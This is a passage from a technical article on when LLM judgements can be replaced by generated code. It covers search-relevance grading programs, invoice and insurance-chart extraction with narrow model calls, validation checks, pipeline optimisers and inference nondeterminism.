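### Why agreement is not accuracy

Nobody had labelled the right answers for these requests, so the figures compare each program only with the model it replaces. Agreement does put a limit on how far their accuracy can differ. Let $g$ be the agreement, $a$ the model's accuracy and $p$ the program's. Wherever the two give the same answer, they are right or wrong together, so their accuracy can differ only on the remaining items:

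$$|p - a| \le 1 - g$$

If a model is right on 85% of items and a program agrees with it on 91% of them, the program's accuracy is between 76% and 94%. Narrowing that range requires labelled data.

Dong and Wang had such data for one test, the ten movie-review queries in a public benchmark. Lao, Zimmerer and colleagues (2025), in *SemBench*, worked out the correct result of each query by replacing the model's judgements with labels that people had already assigned. Six of the ten queries gave Dong and Wang a usable accuracy score. On three of those, compiled code and row-by-row calls were both perfect, although two of the three required only four model calls. The other three queries ask for pairs of reviews that express the same or opposite sentiment, and there the compiled code did much better:

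| Query | One model call per pair | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|
| Q5 | 50% | 90% |
| Q6 | 70% | 100% |
| Q7 | 65% | 100% |

This is surprising, because Alchemist's programs had done badly at telling favourable Yelp reviews from unfavourable ones. The small sample may be part of the reason. Each query covered 100 pairs, which could come from as few as ten reviews on each side, so a perfect score might mean only that the code classified 20 reviews correctly. SemBench normally uses 2,000 rows for these queries.

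The model's low score is easier to believe. When Lao and colleagues ran Q7 with a different model, four existing systems got F1 scores between 0.21 and 0.70. Palimpzest's was 0.68, close to the 0.67 that Dong and Wang measured for its model calls. Dong and Wang do not explain why code did better. Comparing two reviews in one prompt may be harder than labelling each separately, as code can do. If so, a program could have the model label each review once and then compare the labels in code, which would take about 20 calls instead of 100.

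Sometimes the "correct" answers in a benchmark also come from a model. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 programs that each score a chatbot's answer to a question on one of ten criteria, such as relevance, readability or use of specific evidence. For each test set, they kept the 8 to 21 programs that did best on up to 500 labelled examples and combined their votes to choose the better of two answers. The combined vote was correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 Thinking and 50% for guessing.

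| Test set | Source of the labels | Programs | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.8% | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| PandaLM | People | 70.4% | 79.9% | 82.6% |
| MultiPref | People | 72.2% | 75.6% | 68.4% |
| Preference-700K | People and models | 67.8% | 73.7% | 72.1% |

GPT-4 labelled more than half of the test pairs, so "accuracy" on those pairs means agreement with another model. GPT-4.1 scored over 97% on them but only 76% to 80% on the pairs labelled by people. The programs also scored lower on the human-labelled pairs, though the gap between them and GPT-4.1 narrowed. Labels from a model probably inflate the scores of judges that resemble it.

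Programs of this kind can check an answer for signs of quality but cannot check whether its claims are true. Huang and colleagues tested pairs of equally good answers and found that adding irrelevant or invented citations to one answer changed the programs' verdict in 20% of cases. This fault was visible in the code, unlike a model's preferences, and a coding agent reduced the figure to 17% by revising the programs.

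### Programs that grade search results

Search evaluation offers a stricter test, because professional assessors have graded large collections of documents by hand. In TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute, NIST, assessors grade how well each document answers a query. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, tried to replace this grading with ExecJudges, a method in which a model writes programs for each query, or topic.

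Take the query "when was the salvation army founded". Claude Opus 5.5 receives the query, the official definitions of the grades, the usual share of each grade, graded passages from three other topics and five ungraded passages from this one. It writes a Python program that can use word matching, text parsing and simple statistics but cannot call a large language model. For each passage, the program returns four true-or-false values: whether the passage is on the subject, whether it contains some answer, whether it contains the exact answer, and whether it is mainly about the question. A fixed formula outside the program turns these into a grade:

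- 0 if the passage is off the subject
- 1 if it is on the subject but has no answer
- 3 if it has the exact answer and is mainly about the question
- 2 in all other cases

The model writes three programs independently. If they give document $d$ the grades $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, its final grade is their mean, rounded down:

$$\ell(d) = \left\lfloor \frac{g_1(d) + g_2(d) + g_3(d)}{3} \right\rfloor$$

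A passage saying that the Salvation Army began in London in 1865 gets 3 from all three programs. A passage that mentions only when the name came into use gets 1, 0 and 1. The mean of 0.67 rounds down to 0, which matches the NIST assessor's grade. Agichtein and colleagues chose to round down because single programs graded too generously on the development data. On TREC-COVID, however, single programs graded too strictly, and rounding to the nearest grade would have raised the score from 0.508 to 0.576.

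The scores are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. This version penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. The table compares the programs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which graded up to 100 passages per request. In the columns with 16 and 64 labels, the program writer and Sonnet also saw that many human grades for the topic. Deep Learning is a TREC series that uses short passages, Robust04 contains news articles, and TREC-COVID contains titles and abstracts of scientific papers.

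| Collection | Programs, no labels | Sonnet, no labels | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet, 16 labels | Programs, 64 labels | Sonnet, 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.626 | 0.785 | 0.709 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.649 | 0.531 | 0.724 | 0.638 |
| Deep Learning 2021 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.750 | 0.713 | 0.826 | 0.767 |
| Deep Learning 2022 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 | 0.734 | 0.647 |
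| Deep Learning 2023 | 0.490 | 0.538 | 0.607 | 0.604 | 0.651 | 0.665 |
| Robust04 | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 | 0.613 | 0.686 |

Without labels, the programs roughly matched Sonnet on the Deep Learning collections from 2019 to 2022 and fell behind on the other three. The favourable results should be given less weight, because Agichtein and colleagues developed the method on the 2019 and 2020 collections and revised it after trying 2021. They also used three collections they had held back to compare the programs with a Sonnet judge that graded one passage at a time: Deep Learning 2022, Robust04 and TREC-COVID. The programs without labels were significantly worse on all three.

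The results changed when the programs and Sonnet were both given 16 human grades per topic. The programs beat Sonnet on four collections, tied on one and scored about 0.05 lower on Robust04 and TREC-COVID. They also beat a small classifier trained on the same grades on all seven collections. However, classifiers from earlier research, trained on 64 to 256 grades per topic, agreed with NIST better than these programs did, so training a classifier is also worth trying when many labels are available.

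The choice of examples mattered more than their number. On the collections for 2019 to 2021, four examples, one for each grade, produced more than half of the gain from 16. Showing the writer the three passages that a keyword search ranked highest hardly helped, probably because they did not cover every grade. In another test, the writer saw 64 examples per topic, of which fewer than five on average were relevant, and the resulting programs did worse than programs written with no examples. The 16-label results are somewhat optimistic, because Agichtein and colleagues chose a balanced set using grades that the assessors had already assigned, which somebody starting from nothing wouldn't have.

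#### Topics on which the programs fail

The programs did well on topics about a named person or thing, such as "who is robert gray", where a relevant passage has to contain the name. They did worse than the trained classifier when the answer was a number or a comparison, as in "reba mcentire's net worth" and "difference between a hotel and motel". Judging by Robust04 and TREC-COVID, they also seem to do poorly when the documents are long and the description of what counts as relevant is detailed.

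The errors were concentrated in a few topics. Without labels, the programs gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that NIST had given the highest grade in 2019 and 2020, and four topics a year accounted for at least 90% of those mistakes. A good average across many judgements is therefore weak evidence about any one of them, so a developer has to test each judgement separately.

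Disagreement among the three programs did not reveal the bad topics. The share of documents on which they disagreed had no significant correlation with their agreement with NIST. All three came from the same prompt, so they could miss the same things. For example, every program for "what is cold bridging" looked for the phrase "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge", so all of them missed a passage that explained the idea in other words.

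A poor result can also come from a weak model writing the program. When Agichtein and colleagues replaced Opus with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, the score without labels on Deep Learning 2021 fell from 0.653 to 0.344. It makes sense to try a stronger model before deciding that a judgement can't be written as code.

### A test on a labelled sample

The test below applies these findings to a single judgement, such as whether a message asks for a refund. Its sample sizes are rough suggestions.

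1. **Define the possible answers.** Write a sentence or two on what qualifies for each, including the borderline cases.
2. **Label real inputs.** Draw about 200 at random and have someone label them before seeing any model's answers. If one answer is rare, find more examples of it and keep them apart from the random sample. Ask another person to label 50 of the same inputs. If the two people often disagree, the definition probably needs work before anyone writes a program.
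3. **Check consistency.** Run the model five times on each input and note where its answer changes.
4. **Write the program.** Set half of the inputs aside. From the other half, give a strong model the definitions and a few labelled examples of every answer, and ask for a program. Make all corrections using this half only.
5. **Compare.** Run the program and the model on the inputs that were set aside, and check both against the human labels. Count the errors for each answer separately, because a program that never says "refund" can still score 95% if only one message in twenty asks for one.

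Testing a program requires inputs its writer hasn't seen, because a revised program can fit the seen examples better without improving on others. Agichtein and colleagues let the writer revise its programs after seeing their mistakes on 16 labelled passages per topic. Errors on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but agreement on the other passages barely changed. Repairs can work when the original rules are cruder. Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, repaired sets of keyword rules using at most 150 labelled texts and improved accuracy across the full data on eight of nine datasets. Their rules came from automatic tools and contained obvious mistakes, whereas the writer of the search programs had seen the 16 passages before writing its first version.

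A test on 100 inputs will reveal a large difference in accuracy between the program and the model, but not a small one. Suppose the program alone is wrong on 9 inputs and the model alone on 3. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time. With 400 inputs and the same proportions (36 against 12), it would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

| Result on the inputs set aside | What to do |
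|---|---|
| Program and model both match the human labels | Use the program |
| The model matches the labels and the program does not | Read the program's errors, try a stronger writer, and otherwise keep a narrow model call |
| Program and model agree with each other but not with the labels | Revise the definition, since the program has copied the model's mistakes |
| The program matches the labels better than the model does | Use the program, after checking on more inputs |
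| Neither matches the labels, and they differ from each other | Leave the judgement to a person for now |

In a later experiment, Jaber and Jaber saw the program copy the model's mistakes. The compiled answers matched the original agent's on 96.9% of recorded inputs. But the agent recognised only three of the six categories in use, and checking agreement alone would not have revealed this.

### Signs that a judgement resists code

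The program's errors usually show whether it is worth improving further. A missing keyword is easy to add, but four kinds of error are harder to fix.

A paraphrase can express the same idea without using any of the terms in the rule. The passage that the cold-bridging programs missed tells readers to think of anything in a wall other than insulation as a bridge that heat and cold travel across. Sonnet gave it the same grade as the NIST assessor did. If each round of testing turns up new phrasings, a longer list of terms probably won't solve the problem.

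**World knowledge.** Facts that are the same for every input can go into the code, as Philadelphia could in the map task. One of the Salvation Army programs contains the years 1865 and 1878. This is harder when each input requires a different fact. A program that must recognise any brand in a product catalogue needs a list of brands, and somebody has to keep that list up to date.

A word can point to opposite answers depending on its context. Li and colleagues describe a rule that labels product reviews as favourable if they contain "star" or "stars", so it mislabels "one star" reviews. Another rule treats "money" as a sign of a complaint, so it mislabels a review calling a pool the best money the family ever spent. In a spam filter, a model-written rule treated "call" and "message" as signs of a legitimate text, although both words are common in spam. Adding exceptions fixes individual cases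 like "one star", but the list of exceptions keeps growing. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label the texts directly, it was more accurate than their repaired rules on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, a set of biomedical texts, both did poorly.

**Open-ended output.** Code can choose from a list, copy text or fill in a template, but writing a useful summary usually means selecting and rephrasing. AUTO's summarising step was its least consistent and failed its gate even when a model judged whether the texts were equivalent. If staff read ticket summaries only to learn which product a customer has and whether it still works, the program can return those two values instead, and a developer can test each as a separate judgement.

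## Keeping narrow model calls inside a fixed program

When a judgement is hard to express in code, a developer can use a narrow model call for it and write the rest of the program as ordinary code. Trooskens and colleagues fix the call's prompt, output format and trigger at compile time. The trigger is the condition under which the program makes the call. Suppose a program needs the order number from each invoice. The trigger could be that a search of the page's text found no order number. The prompt could ask for the order number on that page, and the output format could allow either eight digits or the word "none". The developer also has to decide what the program does with a reply that doesn't fit the format, such as asking twice more and then passing the invoice to a clerk.

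A reply that fits the format may still be wrong, either by accident or because somebody planted text in the invoice.

### Reading invoices with and without a model

Trooskens and colleagues tested this arrangement on 5,680 invoices from DocILE. *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (2023) introduced this public collection with 6,680 annotated business documents. The invoices come from hundreds of vendors, and the text recognised from the scans is often poor. One program used only regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Another, a compiled program called Code Factory, made a narrow call to Claude Opus 4.5 for each extraction step. For comparison, the same model also processed each document directly and through two agent frameworks, LangChain and AutoGen.

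| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Compiled program with narrow calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 s (median) |
| Direct model call | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 s |
| LangChain | 80.0% | 75.6% | 6.2 s |
| AutoGen | 77.8% | 78.9% | 13.7 s |

Key fields are single values such as the invoice number, date and total, and line items are the rows listing what the customer bought. DocILE's own key-field task also requires locating each value on the page, so these scores probably aren't comparable with other published DocILE results.

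The patterns did worst on customer names (10.1% correct) and currency amounts (9.2%). Trooskens and colleagues report that the patterns' overall shortfall on key fields was 80 percentage points, but the difference between 80.0% and 20.3% is about 60 points. A company that receives most of its invoices from a dozen suppliers could write separate patterns for each supplier's layout and might get much better results.

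Narrow calls matched the direct call on key fields and beat it by 5.9 points on line items. Code Factory divides the extraction into steps and automatically asks again when a reply breaks the format. Either could have contributed to the gain on line items, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. On key fields, where accuracy didn't improve, the reason to compile the surrounding program is that developers can version, test and audit the code.

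The speed advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. About a tenth of the documents needed slow retries, one of which took 183 seconds, and these raised the mean time to 10.3 seconds. If the other documents averaged 2.7 seconds, the slow ones averaged about 78. Trooskens and colleagues don't say whether the times for the other methods are medians or means. If they are means, Code Factory was slower than the direct call on average, though faster on a typical document. A program that retries automatically should limit both the time and the number of attempts.

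Both lead authors work at XY.AI Labs, which may have a commercial interest in such systems, so an independent replication would be useful.

### An insurance decision based on extracted facts

An extracted value matters more when the program uses it to decide something. Trooskens and colleagues give an example from US health insurance, where an insurer often has to approve a drug before it will pay for it. This approval is called prior authorisation. The drug in the example is a GLP-1 agonist, from a class that doctors prescribe for diabetes and weight loss, and the input is a summary of the patient's chart in ordinary prose. Condensed, the program looks like this:

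```python
facts = extract_with_model(chart, max_attempts=3)

if facts.a1c and not (3.0 < facts.a1c < 20.0):
    return human_review("Suspicious A1C")

decision = "DENIED"
if facts.has_t2d_diagnosis:
    decision = "APPROVED"
elif facts.bmi >= 30.0 and facts.has_step_therapy_failure:
    decision = "APPROVED"

log(decision, version="v1.0")
```

The first line contains the only model call. It turns the chart into four values:

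- whether the patient has type 2 diabetes
- the patient's A1C, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar
- the patient's body mass index (BMI)
- whether step therapy has failed, meaning that the patient has tried the treatments the insurer requires first, without success

The next two lines send the case to a person if the A1C is implausible. The program then sets the decision to denial and changes it to approval if the patient has type 2 diabetes. It also approves a patient without diabetes if their BMI is at least 30 and step therapy has failed. The last line records the decision.

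Because the coverage rule is entirely in code, the insurer can change the BMI limit by editing one number. But the program checks the A1C, which the rule never uses, and omits the specification's check that the BMI is between 10 and 100. If the model drops the decimal point from a BMI of 28.4, the program receives 284 and approves the patient if their step therapy has failed.

Even the A1C check has a bug, because Python treats zero as false and so skips the check when the reading is 0. The log entry contains the decision and the rule version but none of the four values, so an auditor couldn't tell from it why the program denied a particular patient. The program is only an illustration, but a review before release should look for mistakes like these.

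### What a format check misses

Suppose the developer adds the missing BMI check. A patient without diabetes has failed step therapy. The patient's BMI is 31.2, up from 28.4 a year ago, and the chart includes both figures. Under its rule, the insurer should approve the drug.

| BMI that the model returns | Format check | Range check (10 to 100) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.2 | Passes | Passes | Approved, correctly |
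| "obese" | Fails | Not reached | The program asks again |
| 312 | Passes | Fails | A person reviews the case |
| 28.4 | Passes | Passes | Denied, wrongly |

The value 28.4 is a plausible number, and it appears in the chart. The code applies the rule correctly and denies the patient. A deterministic rule produces the same decision every time it receives the same input, but the decision is still unsound if the input is wrong.

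Two of the three values in the coverage rule are true-or-false values, which are harder to check because both answers are plausible. If the chart mentions a family history of type 2 diabetes and the model wrongly returns true for a diagnosis, the reply still fits the format and the program approves the drug.

Such errors are common enough to matter. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, asked 21 models to extract values from Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4's replies fit the required format 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values were exactly right, and 46.9% of the replies had every value right. This strict scoring marked "United States" wrong where the answer key had "American", and marked correct items wrong if they were out of order. With partial credit for overlapping words, the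 score for values was 86.9%. Singh and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning where they could, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

Format checks may also become less useful as models improve. According to *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, models with fewer than four billion parameters fail mainly by returning the wrong format. Some copy the definition of the format instead of filling it in. As models get larger, the errors shift towards misread, invented and missing values, which are harder for a program to detect.

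Even strong models can fail when the output format is large. In *ExtractBench* (2026), no frontier model produced valid output for a financial form with 369 fields. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in 93,695 real requests to extract data from web pages, most of them handled by GPT-4o-mini. Nearly all replies fit the format when it was fairly simple, but only about 20% did when fields were nested seven or more levels deep. A narrow call should therefore request only the values that the program will use; the insurance program, for example, could drop the A1C.

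### Checking the value as well as the format

A program can require the model to return evidence along with the value, such as the measurement date and the sentence that contains the BMI. Code can then check that the sentence occurs in the chart and contains the number, which would catch most invented values. This check wouldn't catch the 28.4, because that number is in the chart, but the date might show that the measurement is a year old.

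Code can check some values against others. If the chart gives the patient's height and weight, code can recalculate the BMI. On an invoice, it can add up the line items and compare the sum with the total. These checks take little compute and can catch wrong values that look plausible on their own.

They help less with questions such as whether step therapy has failed, since a patient may have stopped a drug because of side effects or taken it for only a week. For this kind of value, a developer needs charts that people have labelled, and should count how often the extraction leads to a wrong decision. Reading a BMI of 36 as 35 doesn't change the decision here, but reading 31.2 as 28.4 reverses it. The program can also send cases near the limit to a person.

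Testing before release may not be enough. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that checking the format can't detect a value that is plausible but invented, and they recommend monitoring extracted values in production. They did not measure how the accuracy of their narrow calls changes over a long deployment.

### Reducing the number of calls

A narrow call on every document can still be expensive. Code can reduce the cost by discarding documents that the model doesn't need to read. *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (Wei, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for public defenders who search police reports for violent incidents involving firearms. Code first removes reports that contain no word such as "gun" or "weapon". A cheap model then checks whether each remaining report describes a violent incident, and an expensive model reads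 only the reports that pass.

If the code discards a relevant report, no later step can recover it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 reports are relevant, and the word list keeps 3,000 reports, including 950 of the relevant ones. The program avoids 70% of the model calls but loses 50 relevant reports. Those 50 are among 7,000 rejected reports, so a random check of 200 rejects would find none of them about 24% of the time. Running the word list on 200 reports already known to be relevant is more informative, because the same loss rate would produce about ten misses.

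Code can also handle the easy cases and leave only the hard ones to the model. To get the total from an invoice, a program might search for the words "Total due" followed by an amount. It would call the model only if the search found nothing, two different amounts, or a total that didn't match the line items.

This works only if the code can detect when it is likely to be wrong. A pattern that wrongly returns the subtotal on an invoice without itemised rows would never trigger the model call. Checking whether several programs disagree may not help much either, since the three programs that graded search results often made the same mistakes. The DocILE experiment doesn't show how well this arrangement would work on invoices, because Trooskens and colleagues report how often the patterns were right but not how often they returned nothing instead of a wrong value.

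### Generated code that runs small trained models

Code that a model writes can also use other trained models. In *SEMPIPES* (Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter, 2026), a developer describes the information to extract from text, images or sound, and Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a Python function to extract it. The function can download a small pretrained model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing such models, and run it on a local graphics processor. The function doesn't need to call a large language model at run time.

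The generated code used small, specialized models: DeBERTa to sort text into categories, BiomedCLIP for medical images and CLAP for sounds. Ovcharenko and colleagues compared this approach with sending every item to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows accuracy on 10,000 items per task and the total cost of five runs.

| Task | Accuracy, generated code | Accuracy, Gemini on each item | Cost, generated code | Cost, Gemini on each item |
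|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the type of a legal clause | 63.3% | 83.9% | $0.16 | $25.76 |
| Detect pneumonia in chest X-rays | 74.5% | 57.3% | $0.62 | $41.37 |
| Identify environmental sounds | 89.4% | 59.1% | $0.11 | $39.04 |

The code was far cheaper on all three tasks. It was more accurate on images and sounds but much less accurate on text. Ovcharenko and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy on text as 10%, close to the 12 points they measured on 1,000 items, but on 10,000 items the drop was about 21 points.

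There are reasons to be cautious about the favourable results. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an inexpensive model from 2025, and a current model might do much better on X-rays and sounds. The X-ray accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of the images show pneumonia, because a program that always answered "pneumonia" would be right on that same fraction. The cost of the generated code hardly changed between 1,000 and 10,000 items, so that cost presumably includes writing the code but not running the graphics processor.

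Still, the results suggest that a small trained model can be useful for judgements that ordinary rules can't express. Nobody could write reliable rules for recognising a dog's bark in a recording, but a small model trained on sounds can do it with little computation. The model also stays the same until the developer replaces it.

Accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of small model. In another experiment, Ovcharenko and colleagues let their system revise its code repeatedly and keep the version that scored best. On a data-labelling task, the system's code averaged 76.6% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for code written by experts. The researchers attribute the gain to the choice of pretrained model. Accuracy varied widely between the five runs, so a developer should test the specific function the system produces.

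The system mostly checks the form of its output. It runs the extraction function on 50 rows and confirms that the requested columns appear, which can miss wrong values in those columns. For example, one function in the paper converts a small model's label to lower case and then compares it with upper-case names such as "LABEL_0", so the comparison never succeeds. This does no harm if the small model returns "positive" and "negative". If it returned the numbered names, the function would mark every tweet as neutral, and the output would still have the right columns.

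### Letting an optimiser choose which steps become code

A developer with a long pipeline may not know which steps to replace. DocETL, a system for processing documents, lets people describe each step in ordinary language and normally has a model carry it out. Wei and colleagues added an optimiser, MOAR, that rewrites these pipelines. An agent based on GPT-5 chooses from more than 30 kinds of rewrite, including three that move work into code:

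- **Replacement.** Python code takes over the whole step. For instance, a text pattern could extract every sentence that mentions a firearm.
- **Splitting.** Code does the counting and grouping, and a model writes the report.
- **Trimming.** Code cuts each document down to the relevant passages before a model reads it.

MOAR runs each new pipeline on 40 sample documents and measures its cost and accuracy, using a scoring rule the developer supplies. It then picks a promising pipeline to rewrite again. After testing 40 pipelines, it returns pipelines ranging from cheap to accurate, leaving out any pipeline if another is more accurate and costs no more.

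Wei and colleagues compared MOAR with three existing systems on six tasks, including contract analysis and finding errors in medical notes. On each task, MOAR's best pipeline was more accurate than the best pipeline from any of the other systems that could run the task. Of the 29 most accurate pipelines, up to five per task, 48% contained code written by the agent.

Most of that code seems to have trimmed documents instead of replacing the model. Cutting documents to relevant passages appeared nine times, and keeping only the beginning and end appeared eight times. Replacing the model outright was not among the most common rewrites. In one pipeline for contracts, which averaged 7,727 words, code searched for passages likely to contain each type of clause and sent only those passages to the model. This cut costs by 48.76% and raised accuracy by 3.1%.

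Irrelevant text may distract the model, which would explain the gain in accuracy. Singh and colleagues found that the best model extracted 83.0% of values correctly from Wikipedia passages but only 23.7% from meeting transcripts, and they attributed the difference to the transcripts' length. Trimming with code may therefore be worth trying even when cost isn't a concern, provided the code rarely removes the passage containing the answer.

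The 29 pipelines were selected for accuracy, so they don't show how much of the work could move to code if more errors were acceptable. On the contracts, all the rewrites combined reduced the cost by 91.34% with a 2.07% drop in accuracy.

Running the optimiser cost $17 to $188 per task and took about 35 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes. That is a lot for a few hundred short documents but could be worthwhile for a pipeline that runs every day.

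MOAR can guarantee that a rewritten pipeline returns the right fields, but not that it gives the same answers as the original. It relies on the developer's scoring rule to detect a loss of accuracy, and that rule may be unreliable. On a task of finding drug reactions in medical papers, Wei and colleagues used GPT-5 to examine 192 predictions that the official labels counted as wrong. Only 8 were real errors. The papers described the other reactions, but the labels omitted them. An optimiser using such labels could reject a good pipeline.

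An optimiser can also overfit a small sample. The selected pipelines scored an average of 4.7 percentage points lower on new documents than on the 40 documents MOAR had used, and more than 9 points lower on two of the six tasks. Some of that drop is probably due to choosing the best of many pipelines, since a few will happen to suit the sample. The chosen pipeline therefore needs a final test on labelled documents that the optimiser did not use.

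## Generating the program and checking it before use

After deciding which steps to write as code and which to leave to narrow model calls, a developer can have a model write the program. The developer then has to find its mistakes before it handles real inputs. The whole procedure could go like this:

1. Write a specification that states the inputs, the outputs and the rules, including what to do when a value is missing.
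2. Collect random real inputs with correct outputs written by a person, and hide half of these cases from the model, as when testing a single judgement.
3. Decide how much freedom the model gets: a short function inside a template, a plan made of ready-made operations, or a whole program.
4. Generate the code and run the automatic checks. If one fails, give the error to the model and run all the checks again on the new code.
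5. Have a person read the code, then run it on the hidden cases.
6. Release exactly the version that passed, and store it with its specification and tests.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. In the pseudocode that Trooskens and colleagues give for their compiler, the model rewrites the code after a failed check, but the procedure then moves on without repeating that check. If the last check failed, the procedure would release the new code untested. Their actual software may well repeat failed checks, but anyone who copies the pseudocode would need to add the repeat.

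### Why one round of checks can be enough

A program without model calls gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so a test case it handles correctly today will still pass next month. If a developer edits one rule and reruns the tests, the edit caused every changed output.

Neither is true of a model call whose answers vary. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured how often current models' answers vary. Each of 70 prompts asked whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a requirement. The model had to answer "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent every prompt five times on each of two days to 14 commercial deployments, each a model reached through a particular service. In 12 of the 14, the answer to at least one prompt changed.

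The usual remedy is to set the temperature to zero, but most of these models no longer support it. Eight deployments rejected the setting, and Google's four accept it but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. The table shows some of the results from five runs on a single day.

| Model and service | Temperature zero | Prompts with a changed answer (of 70) | Prompts with different evidence (of 70) |
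|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | Rejected | 18 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | Rejected | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | Ignored | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | Applied | 4 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | Applied | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | Applied | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave consistent answers within each day, but on the second day its answers to one or two prompts changed, depending on the service. A one-day test would have missed this change. Suzuki measured whether the answers repeated, not whether they were right.

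A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this variation mainly to how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1.

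A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. When Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a Qwen3 model, the first 102 tokens were always the same. Then 992 answers gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The 1,000 full answers included 80 distinct versions. Short answers vary too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

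Engineers can remove this variation by making the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With that change, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers, though in a separate speed test the change increased the run time from 26 to 42 seconds. Suzuki's server produced identical outputs in all 700 runs over the two days. In a further test with eight requests at a time, switching the feature off changed the answers to 5 of the 70 prompts. The run time was 18% longer with the feature on.

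The slowdown from making answers repeatable depends heavily on the software. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as their normal settings. Xin and colleagues' own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. On a shared server, a single request for a repeatable answer can slow everyone else's requests. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in output for the whole batch.

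The built-in modes don't always work either. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores that models assign to possible next tokens. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs' repeatable modes gave different scores when the researchers varied the batching or the reuse of earlier results. Such differences often leave the answer unchanged, but they could change it. Qin and colleagues built their own server and formally proved that its scores repeat exactly.

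Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can therefore get repeatable model calls, as long as they keep the same type of GPU and server settings. This weakens one argument for compiling, though not for customers of commercial services, who don't control the server.

### Templates, plans and free Python

In Trooskens and colleagues' system, the model writes only 20 to 50 lines of business rules. A tested template supplies the rest, such as database connections, retries and saved progress, so the model can't refer to a database table that doesn't exist. The functions can still be complicated. Their cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code, averaged 23.8, compared with 8 for code written by people. Testing every path would take about three times as many cases.

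Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, gives the model less freedom. The model chooses from 25 ready-made operations, fills in their settings and puts them in order. A plan to list employees who earn more than 40,000 looks like this, slightly simplified:

```json
{"nodes": ["CSVParser", "DataFilter", "CSVExporter"],
 "edges": [["CSVParser", "DataFilter"], ["DataFilter", "CSVExporter"]],
 "parameters": {"CSVParser": {"file_path": "employees.csv"},
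                "DataFilter": {"condition": "salary > 40000"},
                "CSVExporter": {"output_path": "output.csv"}}}
```

Fixed software checks the plan before any code exists. It confirms that every operation exists, that the connections refer to operations in the plan, and that each operation's output is the right type for the next one. It also rejects loops, unconnected operations, operations with more than one input, and missing settings. If the plan passes, the software assembles a Python program from prewritten code. The checks don't cover what the settings mean, so a plan with "salary < 40000" would also pass.

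Harikumar compared this method with two models that wrote Python directly. Its planner was GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and cheaper than either model. A task counted as solved only if all three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks (50 of each kind) | PlanCompiler | GPT-4.1, free Python | Claude Sonnet 4.6, free Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 operations | 50 | 38 | 30 |
| 5–8 operations | 50 | 36 | 23 |
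| 8–10 operations | 44 | 34 | 27 |
| More than 10 operations | 48 | 38 | 36 |
| Missing values, data types and column names | 44 | 20 | 26 |
| Storing data in a database and reading it back | 42 | 36 | 45 |
| All 300 | 278 (93%) | 202 (67%) | 187 (62%) |

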